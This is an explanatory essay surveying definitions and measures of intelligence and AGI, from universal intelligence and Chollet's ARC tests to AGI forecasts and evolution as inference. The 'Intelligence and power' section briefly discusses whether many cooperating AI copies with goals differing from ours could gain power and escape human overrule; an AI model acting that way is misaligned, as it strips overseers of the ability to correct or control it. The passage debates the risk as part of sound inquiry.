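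Pereyda and Holder (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, measure intelligence using existing tests. Other researchers have sampled environments by generating random programs, but Pereyda and Holder object that this needs enormous samples (one earlier attempt used 100,000 environments) and that the programs needn't resemble any real problem. They estimate how complex each test is and how much it differs from the others, then use these two measurements to place the tests as points in a space. Complex tests that differ from one another enclose a large volume. An AI system's results shrink the shape, and the remaining volume is the system's AIQ.

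Pereyda and Holder define the complexity of a test as the size of the smallest program that can reach a given mark, averaged over all possible marks. If a 10-bit program can get any mark up to 50% and higher marks need a 30-bit program, the complexity is 20 bits. Legg and Hutter had deliberately avoided weighting environments this way. They imagined an extremely complicated environment that is easy because it gives full reward whatever the agent does. Pereyda and Holder would give it a low complexity, while universal intelligence gives it a low weight because its description is long.

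AIQ also gives a system more credit for doing equally well on a more complex test, whereas universal intelligence gives complex environments less weight. If the third of the three environments above were the hardest, a measure like AIQ would tend to favour B. Pereyda and Holder admit that they can't find the smallest program for a real test, and that a poor substitute could make the results highly inaccurate. The choice of substitute and the choice of tests affect AIQ much as the choice of reference machine affects universal intelligence. Pereyda and Holder have tried the method only on simple problems, so it's too early to say how well it would compare advanced AI systems.

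Universal intelligence is still used as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes it as a rough yardstick for discussing AI that reaches and then surpasses human ability, with AIXI at the top. This requires only a continuous scale, so there is no need to specify the exact score at which a system becomes superintelligent. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) treats universal intelligence as one facet of a broader ability to produce new examples of a concept from given ones. For universal intelligence, the concept is behaviour that earns the most reward.

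### Should resources count?

The universal intelligence measure doesn't limit the time, memory or energy an agent can use, so it rates a huge table of the right answers as highly as a program that works them out. Leike and Hutter use this fact in one of their proofs. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, an agent that copies AIXI's first ten moves from a table and then does nothing useful will score within a thousandth of AIXI. With ten possible signals from the environment at each step, the table would need about 1.1 billion entries.

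Legg and Hutter leave resources out of their definition of intelligence because they think mentioning them is either "superfluous, or wrong". In their view, a machine that succeeds everywhere is useful however it works. If limits on computing are a basic fact about the world, any real agent already has to cope with them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. We also would not consider a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller.

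The argument about the rat shows that efficiency isn't the same as intelligence, but it doesn't show that resources are irrelevant. If two students get the same mark, but one took an hour and the other took a month, most people would consider the faster one more intelligent. Wang's definition of intelligence requires limited resources, so by his definition AIXI isn't intelligent, because it has unlimited computing power. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) defines intelligence more modestly, as a weighted sum of scores on a finite list of tasks, and treats it as a property of an algorithm together with its hardware. This lets researchers compare the same algorithm on two computers, and the energy that each uses.

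### Efficient cross-domain optimization

Yudkowsky thinks a definition of intelligence has to include resources. In October 2008 he defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". He measures optimization in bits. "Cross-domain" means that an agent can optimize across many kinds of problem, as humans do when they build both dams and hives, while beavers build only dams and bees only hives. The summary in *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* accounts for efficiency by dividing optimization power by the resources needed, or by the amount of optimization that went into making the system.

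Yudkowsky explained his criteria in the follow-up essay *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* in three parts. First, a definition should describe what intelligence does, not what it looks like. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, fails this criterion, and he compares it to telling an aircraft designer that anything indistinguishable from a bird must be able to fly. Second, a definition should give quantities, just as a designer needs to know how much lift a wing provides and not only whether the machine left the ground. Third, it shouldn't be parochial, as a "Fly-Q" test standardized on the average pigeon would have been for the Wright brothers.

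Universal intelligence meets these three criteria about as well as his own definition does. He also wants to compare minds that have different goals, and to recognize intelligence by watching a system without assuming what it wants. He can't compare minds by the average utility they achieve, because multiplying all of a mind's utilities by five changes the average but not the mind's preferences. Legg and Hutter avoid this problem by specifying the goals, as rewards between 0 and 1. This works for an agent we can test, but it's less helpful for judging an unfamiliar system already pursuing its own goals.

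A definition should also allow for creative shortcuts. In real life, a player could win a chess game by snatching the opponent's queen off the board, but a chess test doesn't allow that move. Yudkowsky would also like a practical test, but he gives up on having one because it conflicts with the other criteria. Finally, the definition should give a high score to anything that could build a Dyson sphere and a low score to anything that couldn't build a wooden wagon even if it had hands and wanted to.

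### Hanson's production function

Robin Hanson replied that dividing optimization by resources makes little sense. In Yudkowsky's own example, one mind achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, so both have the same ratio. But if each guess takes one operation, random guessing will typically achieve about 40 bits with a trillion operations and about 41 with two trillion. So the first mind may be no better than guessing, while the second is far better.

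Hanson recommended using economists' production functions, which describe how a system's output on a task depends on its inputs and features. Suppose one planning program finds solutions worth 20 bits in an hour and 22 bits in four hours, while another finds ones worth 12 bits in an hour and 36 in four. The first is better for urgent jobs, and the second gains far more from extra time. A production function captures both facts, which a single ratio can't do. Hanson would then ask how much output changes when one input changes and the others stay the same.

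Yudkowsky answered that this still divides output by resources, only in smaller steps. Between one hour and four, the first program gains two thirds of a bit per extra hour and the second gains eight. He also doubted that economists could measure the inputs and outputs of a mind. Production functions work best for goods that come in interchangeable units, like bushels of wheat. Ideas don't come in such units, since a second copy of a design is worth almost nothing to someone who already has the first. Market prices can put a value on different goods, but people set those prices, and stupid investors will set them badly. We therefore can't take an economy's own prices for granted when measuring how intelligent the entire economy is.

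A similar problem arises within a single mind. An AI that used its resources perfectly would gain nothing by moving a little processing time or memory from one task to another. But if we see a program give up one unit of memory for two of processing time, we can't tell whether memory is worth twice as much as processing time or whether the program wastes memory.

These objections show that production functions are hard to apply to minds, but they don't show that the ratio works. Yudkowsky conceded that dividing by total resources was "handwaving", and that he might have to settle for a partial ordering. One mind would count as more intelligent than another if it did better with the same resources, and some pairs couldn't be ranked. The two planning programs are such a pair, because neither is better at every time limit. He still thought resources had to count somehow, so that natural selection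 wouldn't look as intelligent as human engineers merely because it had billions of years to work with.

A partial ordering does not by itself solve the problem of the reference machine. If A did at least as well as B in every environment and better in some, it would have the higher universal intelligence whatever the weights, but Leike and Hutter proved that this never happens when all computable environments are included. Wherever two agents first act differently in a way that matters, one environment gives the maximum reward for one choice and nothing for the other, and another environment does the reverse. A partial ordering can therefore rank agents only if someone first limits the list of tasks, and people may disagree about the list.

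### The fool with the password

A fool who learns the password to a rich stranger's bank account can achieve many more goals than before, such as buying a yacht or hiring a lawyer. If intelligence is defined as the ability to achieve goals, the password seems to have made the fool more intelligent.

Universal intelligence avoids this because it averages over many environments, and the password is useless in nearly all of them. If the password is 40 random bits, describing an environment where it opens an account takes about 40 more bits, which reduces that environment's weight by a factor of about a trillion. The fool could also always type a password when told it, so being told this one changed the fool's situation but not the rule by which the fool chooses actions.

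Yudkowsky's definition gives the right answer only with a further assumption, that the password itself counts as a resource or as optimization that someone else did beforehand. The fool has then used 40 bits to get 40 bits. Without that assumption, the fool gets 40 bits for a few seconds' work, because random typing would almost never achieve the same result as typing a correct 40-bit password. The "cross-domain" requirement doesn't exclude the case, because money is useful in so many domains.

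Wealth is similar, if we count the resources a person needs and not those they own. Someone who can fix a leak for $5 doesn't become less intelligent by inheriting a million dollars. Authority is harder to deal with. A president can move an army with one phone call, which is extraordinarily efficient if we count only the call. Counting the soldiers as resources corrects for this, but the president may have gained command of them partly through skill, and it seems wrong to count the results of skill against the president. We could instead measure from before the president's career began, but then the result would also depend on family, timing and luck. To separate these from ability, we would have to see how the same person did from many different starting points.

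A machine that cannot act presents the opposite problem. If someone cuts every cable that leads out of a chess computer, it can no longer affect anything, so its optimization power, measured by actual effects, is the same as a metal box's. But the computer would win games if someone reconnected the cables, and the box would not. Universal intelligence already depends on what an agent would do in hypothetical situations, since no agent ever meets every computable environment. Both definitions can therefore count the isolated computer as intelligent, as long as they refer to what it would do with a working connection. But if it had never had a connection and nobody knew how to make one, we could not find out what it would do. Legg and Hutter say that intelligence without goals or effects would be unobservable and of no practical consequence.

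### Intelligence and power

The same question has come up in the debate about the dangers of AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, and was asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel (2026) accepts the point in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He adds that Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived by this definition, and thinks he had defined power rather than intelligence.

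Patel argues that power comes mainly from the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, and much less from brilliant scheming. The people who are best at abstract reasoning don't rule the world. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and was buried in an unmarked grave. Patel thinks having many people like Trevithick helped Britain build an empire, so intelligence may add more to a society's power than to the intelligent person's own. He says developers are making AI systems more intelligent by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, and that skill at those tasks isn't strongly correlated with power. He expects automated firms to outcompete others in the usual commercial ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

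Stalin is a good counterexample to Patel's short definition but not to universal intelligence, which averages performance over all computable environments. His rule of the Soviet Union shows how he did in only one environment. To estimate his score, we would have to test him in a vast number of others, most of which have no secret police or party for him to take over. However, this doesn't affect Patel's main argument. People who worry about AI care about what it could do in our world, and a high average doesn't guarantee power here.

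Patel's evidence from human careers has a weakness that Yudkowsky had identified in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. Data on what human intelligence is worth cover only differences between humans. Yudkowsky asks how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund. A physicist and a president may differ in power for reasons that have little to do with intelligence, but a chimpanzee couldn't do either job. So even if intelligence explains little about which humans have power, a much larger gap in intelligence could still matter a great deal.

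In a reply to Patel, a commenter says that humans have to combine abilities found in different people. A great physicist may be hopeless with people, and a leader may have no idea what physics and engineering could do with the labour they command. An AI might have both kinds of ability and run as thousands of nearly identical copies working toward the same goals. The commenter assumes that the copies would cooperate, that their goals would differ from ours, and that people would give them opportunities to act. Patel gives no reason to doubt that the copies would cooperate, and his point about Britain suggests how much power a large group of able inventors can have. If automated firms do outcompete the rest, the power of AI systems will depend heavily on whether people can still overrule them.

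## Intelligence as the ability to learn, and where general intelligence begins

Universal intelligence measures results, so an agent that learns quickly can get the same score as one that had the answers built in. Wang and François Chollet, an AI researcher who was at Google when he published his definition in 2019, both focus on learning instead. Wang's definition describes how a system works when its knowledge and resources are insufficient, while Chollet's compares the skill a system reaches with the knowledge and practice it needed.

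### Adaptation, in Wang's sense

Wang defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. He uses "adapt" in a broad sense. A system has sufficient knowledge if it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly. It has sufficient resources if it can run that procedure, and the scarce resource is usually time.

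Suppose a delivery company wants the shortest route through ten stops. There are about 3.6 million possible orders, and a computer that checks a million per second can try them all in under four seconds. With 20 stops there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and the same method takes about 77,000 years. The company still knows a perfect procedure, but it takes too long to use. If the company also has to guess the traffic on a road that opened yesterday, it no longer has a perfect procedure.

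Wang spells out the insufficiency as three conditions. The system is finite, so it has to manage its memory and speed. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless. It is also open, so nobody restricts the information or tasks it receives. Openness makes Wang's requirement stricter than Herbert Simon's bounded rationality, in which a decision-maker has limited knowledge and time. A limited system that accepts only the tasks it can handle could satisfy Simon's idea but not Wang's.

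Wang's "adaptation" differs from biological adaptation in that it happens within the lifetime of a single system and depends on that system's experience. It also refers to the attempt rather than the outcome. If a courier has found a bridge open every day for a year and plans a route across it, the plan is adaptive in Wang's sense even on the day the bridge closes, because Wang judges the choice by past experience. A biological adaptation, by contrast, exists because its earlier versions worked.

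According to Wang, the opposite of intelligence is having a fixed ability, which we call instinct in animals and computation in computers. A sorting program therefore has no intelligence, however useful it is, and nor does the table of perfect moves for noughts and crosses or a thermostat whose rule never changes. Wang accepts that an instinctive system is simpler and more efficient in a stable environment, and that nothing works in a completely unpredictable one.

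The definition also affects what one can say about superintelligence. If intelligence is a set of solvable problems, machines can easily become more intelligent than people, since their set keeps growing and ours hardly changes. Wang thinks of intelligence as a principle that humans already follow. A machine that follows it too might be much more powerful than us at some tasks, but he expects that we could still understand it. That offers limited reassurance, because we can understand the principles of a chess program and still not know why it made a particular move.

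### What the commentators said

In a 2018 survey by Monett and Lewis, 58.6% of 567 respondents agreed with Wang's definition. Hammer and Lofthouse (2021), in *State of AI at the dawn of 2021*, report that it received more agreement than any other definition in the survey, though some respondents disputed the limit on resources and the need to adapt in real time. Both work on NARS, the reasoning system that Wang designed around his definition. After the survey, the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* invited 110 experts to comment on Wang's article. It published 20 commentaries in 2020, and the commentators reached no consensus.

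Shane Legg, one of the commentators, and Hutter had already argued that resource limits don't belong in a definition of intelligence. Wang replies that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, stated or not, and that people don't usually call it intelligent to try every possibility and pick the best. He says that Legg and Hutter are working on a different problem, not that they are wrong. Oddly, his position implies that if the delivery company bought a computer fast enough to try every order of 20 stops, planning the route would no longer call for intelligence. Wang can accept this because his condition applies to a system's whole situation, not to each task, and an open system will soon meet a task that is too hard for the new computer.

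Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, preferred an older definition by John McCarthy, who helped to found AI as a field. *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, by mkschleg, quotes it as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes Stalin's army and secret police, since they aren't part of anyone's computation. It is less clear whether it excludes the fool's password, because a password is information.

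McCarthy's definition also requires us to know what counts as a goal. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* summarizes a 2016 post in which Sutton borrowed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's answer that a system has a goal when thinking of it that way helps an observer understand its behaviour. By that test a thermostat could have a goal, and so perhaps a trace of intelligence, while Wang would say it has no intelligence. Sutton's and Wang's views are otherwise more similar than they seem, since Wang's online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals with insufficient knowledge and resources. They still differ on whether success counts as intelligence when a system has all the knowledge and time it needs.

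Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, thought success should count for more. They describe two kinds of intelligent system that Wang's definition might leave out. A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely runs short. Bees, for example, navigate by landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarization of light on cloudy days, and a running record of their own speed and direction. A "Fragile Genius" does something remarkable but can't cope with shortage, like a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably get dressed. They add that most of us are Fragile Geniuses, since we would struggle to find food without technology.

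The composer is the weaker counterexample. Wang judges sufficiency at the moment a task begins, and nobody starting an original symphony has a procedure that guarantees a good one. The composer also learned to compose, despite having less success with getting dressed. The bee is harder for Wang to answer, but it has to learn its own landmarks, so Wang could call that part of its navigation intelligent and the rest instinct. Crosby and Shevlin also imagine an expert with ample knowledge in every domain. Wang would have to deny that such a system is intelligent, which departs significantly from ordinary usage.

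Another commentator, Thórisson (2020), doubts in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources* that the expert could exist. He says that even an hour's walk through a city involves too many interacting variables for anyone to work out every response in advance and store it in a table. He considers Wang's definition the most important so far, and thinks its key point is that an intelligent system must create new programs for itself. This would explain why people stop calling a technique AI once it becomes ordinary software.

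Thórisson considers the word "adaptation" too broad. Sand adapts to the shape of a bucket, and species adapt through natural selection, but neither can take on an arbitrary extra demand. Someone washing dishes can agree to break nothing or to finish by noon, and can also invent such conditions. Thórisson therefore proposes "discretionarily constrained adaptation", meaning adaptation that the system or someone else can restrict at will. The qualification separates thinking from evolution, but it needs a page of explanation.

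Stone (2020) had found that weakness in the original definition in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*. He points out that nobody can tell what "insufficient knowledge and resources" means without reading two and a half pages of commentary, so the definition fails Wang's own requirement of exactness. He doesn't object to it as one definition among many, but he doesn't want a narrow definition to decide what counts as AI. He also thinks governments should regulate AI sector by sector, because it isn't one thing.

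Wang had conceded part of this in his article, which says that no working definition is the correct one and that several have value. He argues for choosing one because each requires a different design, so a team that tries to copy the brain, pass for human and solve practical problems all at once will run into conflicts unless it puts one aim first. This is a good argument for settling on one definition within a project, but it gives no reason for a whole field to do the same.

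Hammer and Lofthouse use the requirement that a system learn while in use to criticize mainstream AI. They compare a network that stops learning after release to a firefly that hatches already able to catch its prey, because in both cases the improvement happened beforehand. In 2021 the comparison fitted most systems. It fits language models less clearly, because a model whose weights stay fixed can still work out the rules of an unfamiliar game from the moves so far and its own notes. Whether that counts as adaptation in Wang's sense depends on whether the notes are part of the system. The same uncertainty affects the tests that Chollet's definition inspired.

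### Chollet's ratio

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a learning system turns experience and priors (the knowledge it starts with) into skill at tasks that are new to it. In an interview quoted in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), he says that intelligence is a process and skill is its output. A developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task by building in enough rules or supplying enough practice data, so skill alone is weak evidence about the process.

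In words, his formula is roughly this:

intelligence = the average, over a range of tasks, of value × difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

For each task, we set a level of skill and consider the courses of training that would bring the system up to it. Value is how much weight we choose to give that skill. The other three quantities are measured as fractions of the length of the shortest program that performs the task at that level. Priors are the fraction the system already has at the start. Experience is the relevant new information it takes in during training, which can add up to more than 1 if the system keeps forgetting. Difficulty measures how far the system has to go beyond its training, and is the fraction that still couldn't be obtained from the priors and the simplest solution to the practice problems.

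Suppose the shortest program that plays a new card game well is 1,000 bits long. Two players start with 200 of those bits, and the difficulty for both is 0.4. One remembers everything and takes in 800 bits, so its score is 0.4/(0.2 + 0.8), or 0.4. The other forgets so much that it needs 3,800 bits to play equally well, so its score is 0.4/(0.2 + 3.8), or 0.1. A third player has the whole program built in. It plays as well as the others, but its score is zero because it has nothing left to work out, which makes the difficulty zero.

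Like universal intelligence, the formula relies on the lengths of shortest programs, which nobody can calculate in general. But while universal intelligence covers every computable environment, Chollet holds that intelligence is always relative to a scope, and that we can compare two systems only within a shared scope and only if their priors are similar. This makes people hard to compare with language models, which are trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The formula counts only the part of that text that helps with a given task, and nobody can say exactly how large that part is.

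*On a measure of intelligence* accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence, but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence comes down to it. This reservation seems fair. Most patients would consider a doctor intelligent if she now made better diagnoses than any of her classmates, even if she had taken twice as long as they did to train.

### The ARC tests

Along with the definition, Chollet published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill in every closed shape", and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, which limits the test-taker's experience of it to a handful of examples. To control for priors, Chollet designed the puzzles to require only what he calls Core Knowledge,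 such as a basic grasp of objects, counting and shapes, which he takes to be innate in humans.

Developers eventually beat the first version, ARC-AGI-1, with large amounts of computing. A harder one, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025, and the best entry in that year's competition solved 24% of the private puzzles, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls that year's main technique a "refinement loop", in which a system writes a candidate program for a puzzle, checks it against the examples and improves it. By July 2026, ARC Prize, the organization that runs the tests, had recorded a 97.5% score on ARC-AGI-1 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

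*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, and takes this to support Chollet's view. But its evidence is an analysis of cost, and Chollet's formula does not divide by cost. A system could learn a rule from two examples and still spend a lot on electricity to do so.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, comes closer to measuring experience. It consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to discover the controls and the goal by playing. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. A player who needs more actions than the baseline has needed more experience. At launch, the best AI system scored about half a percent.

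On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of scores for it, one from each of two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can see and remember. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

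| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. Astra did better under the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none" than under the Standard harness at maximum effort. The best run under the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

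OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explain that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out each game again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Changing both settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Bigio and Sanders estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

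OpenAI has a point, because a person who lost every unwritten thought after each move would probably play badly too. ARC Prize answers that a neutral harness lets it compare models from different companies on equal terms, and that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games by keeping notes. Chollet's definition can't settle the dispute, because it applies to a system and doesn't specify whether the system's memory comes from the model or from the software around it. But it is a mistake to compare scores from different harnesses. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage did this by setting Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement in a few months.

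With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In Chollet's terms, it needed less experience of the games than people did. Whether it is also more intelligent than people in his sense depends on its priors. The test controls these only by using games that require nothing beyond Core Knowledge, so a model can still use what it learned from a vast amount of text and code about other games. Human testers had also played games before, but not on that scale.

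ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It called Astra's results a major milestone but didn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world. When it launched the test, it had also said that a perfect score would not prove a system is AGI.

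### Drawing the line for AGI

Researchers began to use the term AGI in the 2000s because they thought mainstream AI had given up its original aim and settled for building useful tools. Wang notes that "human-level AI" suggests a more advanced version of the same thing, whereas many AGI researchers thought that general systems differ in kind from specialized ones. Most of the recent definitions leave out this distinction and set a threshold instead, so they must specify whom a system has to match and at what.

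Legg, who helped coin the term AGI, has described it as performing better than a typical human on virtually all the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Marcus, in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, objects that he and Legg had not discussed it in quite this way a year earlier, and that the change "dramatically moves the goal posts". Because a typical person can't prove a theorem or translate Finnish, a system could meet Legg's threshold and still be worse than a professional at every profession.

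*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Fiedel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses a scale instead of a single threshold. The levels are Emerging (about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better), Competent (at least as good as the median skilled adult), Expert (the 90th percentile), Virtuoso (the 99th) and Superhuman (better than everyone). The paper rates narrow and general systems separately, and it classified the ChatGPT of the time as an Emerging AGI. The scale makes it easier to describe a system that is between thresholds, but the rating depends on how many tasks must reach the level. A system at the 95th percentile on 60 tasks out of 100 and the 20th on the rest is an Expert if most tasks are enough, but is below Competent if every task must reach the level.

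*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures it with the tests that psychologists give people. The tests cover ten abilities, based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence and weighted at 10% each. They include general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory storage. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 about 57%, and both scored zero for long-term memory storage. The total can hide a gap like this, because a system with perfect marks for the other nine abilities would score 90% even though it remembered nothing from one day to the next, which would disqualify a person from most jobs.

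Wang argues that intelligence tests designed for people can be misleading when given to machines. People have fairly similar innate abilities, he says, so a person who solves more test problems has probably learned better. A computer might score high because it was specially designed or trained for that test, and be unable to learn anything else. Testing ten abilities instead of one makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

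*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* criticizes Chollet's approach for the opposite fault, that it may define AGI so narrowly that a test measures skill at one class of puzzle. The paper also says that a system can outperform an educated adult on tasks that need knowledge while staying near the bottom on the novel reasoning that ARC isolates. This was reasonable in June 2026, but by September Astra was no longer near the bottom. The paper also objects that neither Chollet's definition nor the psychological ones settle whether performing tasks on request is enough for general intelligence, or whether a system must also set its own goals. This criticism has held up better.

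OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An advantage of this economic standard is that customers and employers supply much of the evidence, but a system can stop meeting it without changing. Suppose a system qualifies because it outperforms people at work worth $60 out of every $100 in the economy. Its success then leads to competition that cuts the price of that work to $20, while the other work is still worth $40. The system now outperforms people at only a third of the work by value, so it no longer qualifies.

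Some philosophers and scientists think AGI has already arrived. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* discusses a *Nature* commentary arguing that it has, by reasonable standards. On this view, autonomy matters for moral responsibility but isn't part of intelligence. A reader replied that this misses the objection, which was that general intelligence requires autonomy, not that it consists of autonomy. The same reader suspects that people who say intelligence requires a body really mean that it requires responding to feedback from the environment. If so, the games in ARC-AGI-3 already provide some of that feedback without a body, though it is much simpler than the feedback a kitchen provides.

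### How the definition moves the date

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has separate questions on when a "weakly general" AI and the "first general AI system" will arrive. A weakly general AI must be a single system that can pass a version of the Turing test, answer questions that depend on what a pronoun refers to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. The first general AI system must pass a longer and harder Turing test, score highly across many academic subjects and in programming, and have the robotic skill to assemble a complicated model car. On 26 July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for the weakly general AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first general AI system, from about 1,900.

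The four-year gap partly reflects a forecast about robots, since a system that did everything else perfectly would fail the second question if it couldn't build the car. The first question allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, which is a sensible way to control for experience, as Chollet would recommend. But developers train large models on much of the internet, so a model may be good enough at mathematics and still not qualify.

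The Forecasting Research Institute used a stricter definition of AGI in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The system must be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) in 2047.

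These dates are conditional on arrival happening at all, so they are earlier than the unconditional dates would be. With an 80% chance of arrival overall, and a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 if it ever does, the chance of arrival by 2050 is only about 40%. The unconditional chance therefore reaches 50% some time after 2050.

Different people answered the two surveys, so the definition doesn't account for the whole gap between 2032 and 2050. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The two Metaculus questions better show the effect of wording because they draw on the same community, although different members may have answered each one. Both sets of forecasts predate Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3.

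## Are evolution and markets intelligent?

Definitions of AGI compare machines with people. Other writers use a much wider standard and say that evolution learns or that markets think. They can cite the exact mathematical result that the frequencies of variants in a population can change by the same formula as a reasoner's probabilities.

### One formula for variants and hypotheses

Suppose three variants make up 50%, 30% and 20% of a population, and leave 1, 2 and 4 offspring each. If p is a variant's frequency, w its fitness and w̄ the population average, its frequency in the next generation is

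p' = p × w/w̄

The average is 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.9, so the new frequencies are 0.263, 0.316 and 0.421. Biologists call this the replicator equation.

Now suppose someone chooses one of three bags of sweets, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and draws a red sweet from it. Red sweets make up 10% of the first bag, 20% of the second and 40% of the third. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence, multiplies each bag's probability by its chance of producing a red sweet, then divides by the overall chance of a red sweet, 0.19. The new probabilities are again 0.263, 0.316 and 0.421. Fitness corresponds to the chance of the evidence under each hypothesis. Unlike a probability, fitness can be greater than 1, but this doesn't affect the result because only the ratios matter.

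Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, noticed this independently. Some conclusions carry over from one subject to the other. Suppose one variant leaves 2 offspring every year, while another leaves 4 in wet years and an average of 0.5 in dry years. If wet and dry years alternate, the second has the higher yearly average (2.25), but over two years it only doubles while the first quadruples, so the first takes over. In the same way, a hypothesis that makes every observation fairly likely can beat one that makes half of them very likely and the rest very unlikely.

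But the replicator equation is more general than Bayes' rule. Harper points out that a variant's fitness may depend on the whole population, as it did when the spread of trees shaded every plant in the forest. Bayes' rule would behave like that only if evidence for a hypothesis weakened merely because someone had come to believe it. Shalizi accordingly says that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation, and doesn't claim the reverse.

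Campbell (2016), in *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference*, argues that any process involving a Bayesian update is Bayesian inference by definition, so natural selection is inference without a mind. But savings accounts would also qualify. If accounts holding £50, £30 and £20 grow to 1, 2 and 4 times their size, their shares of the total change from 50%, 30% and 20% to 26.3%, 31.6% and 42.1%, as in a Bayesian update. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, points out that many systems grow in this way without inferring anything. He also mentions a 2025 proposal by Bettencourt and colleagues to redefine fitness as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. That would make the match exact by definition, but we would learn nothing new about organisms from it.

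Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, thinks the analogy as it stands does little more than match up labels. The same equation can also describe a mind. In *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026), the variables are an agent's probabilities, and the agent uses the equation to update them. The equation is a model of reasoning in this case because of what the variables stand for, which the formula doesn't determine.

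### Mutation, luck and foresight

The formula can't introduce new variants. A variant with a frequency of zero stays at zero however fit it would be, just as a reasoner who assigns a hypothesis zero probability can never come to believe it. Real populations gain new variants by mutation.

Suppose a tenth of the offspring of the fittest variant are born as the least fit one. The new frequencies are then 0.305, 0.316 and 0.379. The change can still be split into two steps, a Bayesian update and then a redistribution of the frequencies by mutation. Akyıldız (2017), in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, compared the combination to tracking a hidden object that moves between observations. Someone looking for a cat updates on a noise from the kitchen, then allows for the cat having moved since. Evolution with mutation can therefore still be interpreted as inference,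 but the interpretation is weaker, because the person allows for movement since cats move, whereas mutations occur whether or not the environment has changed.

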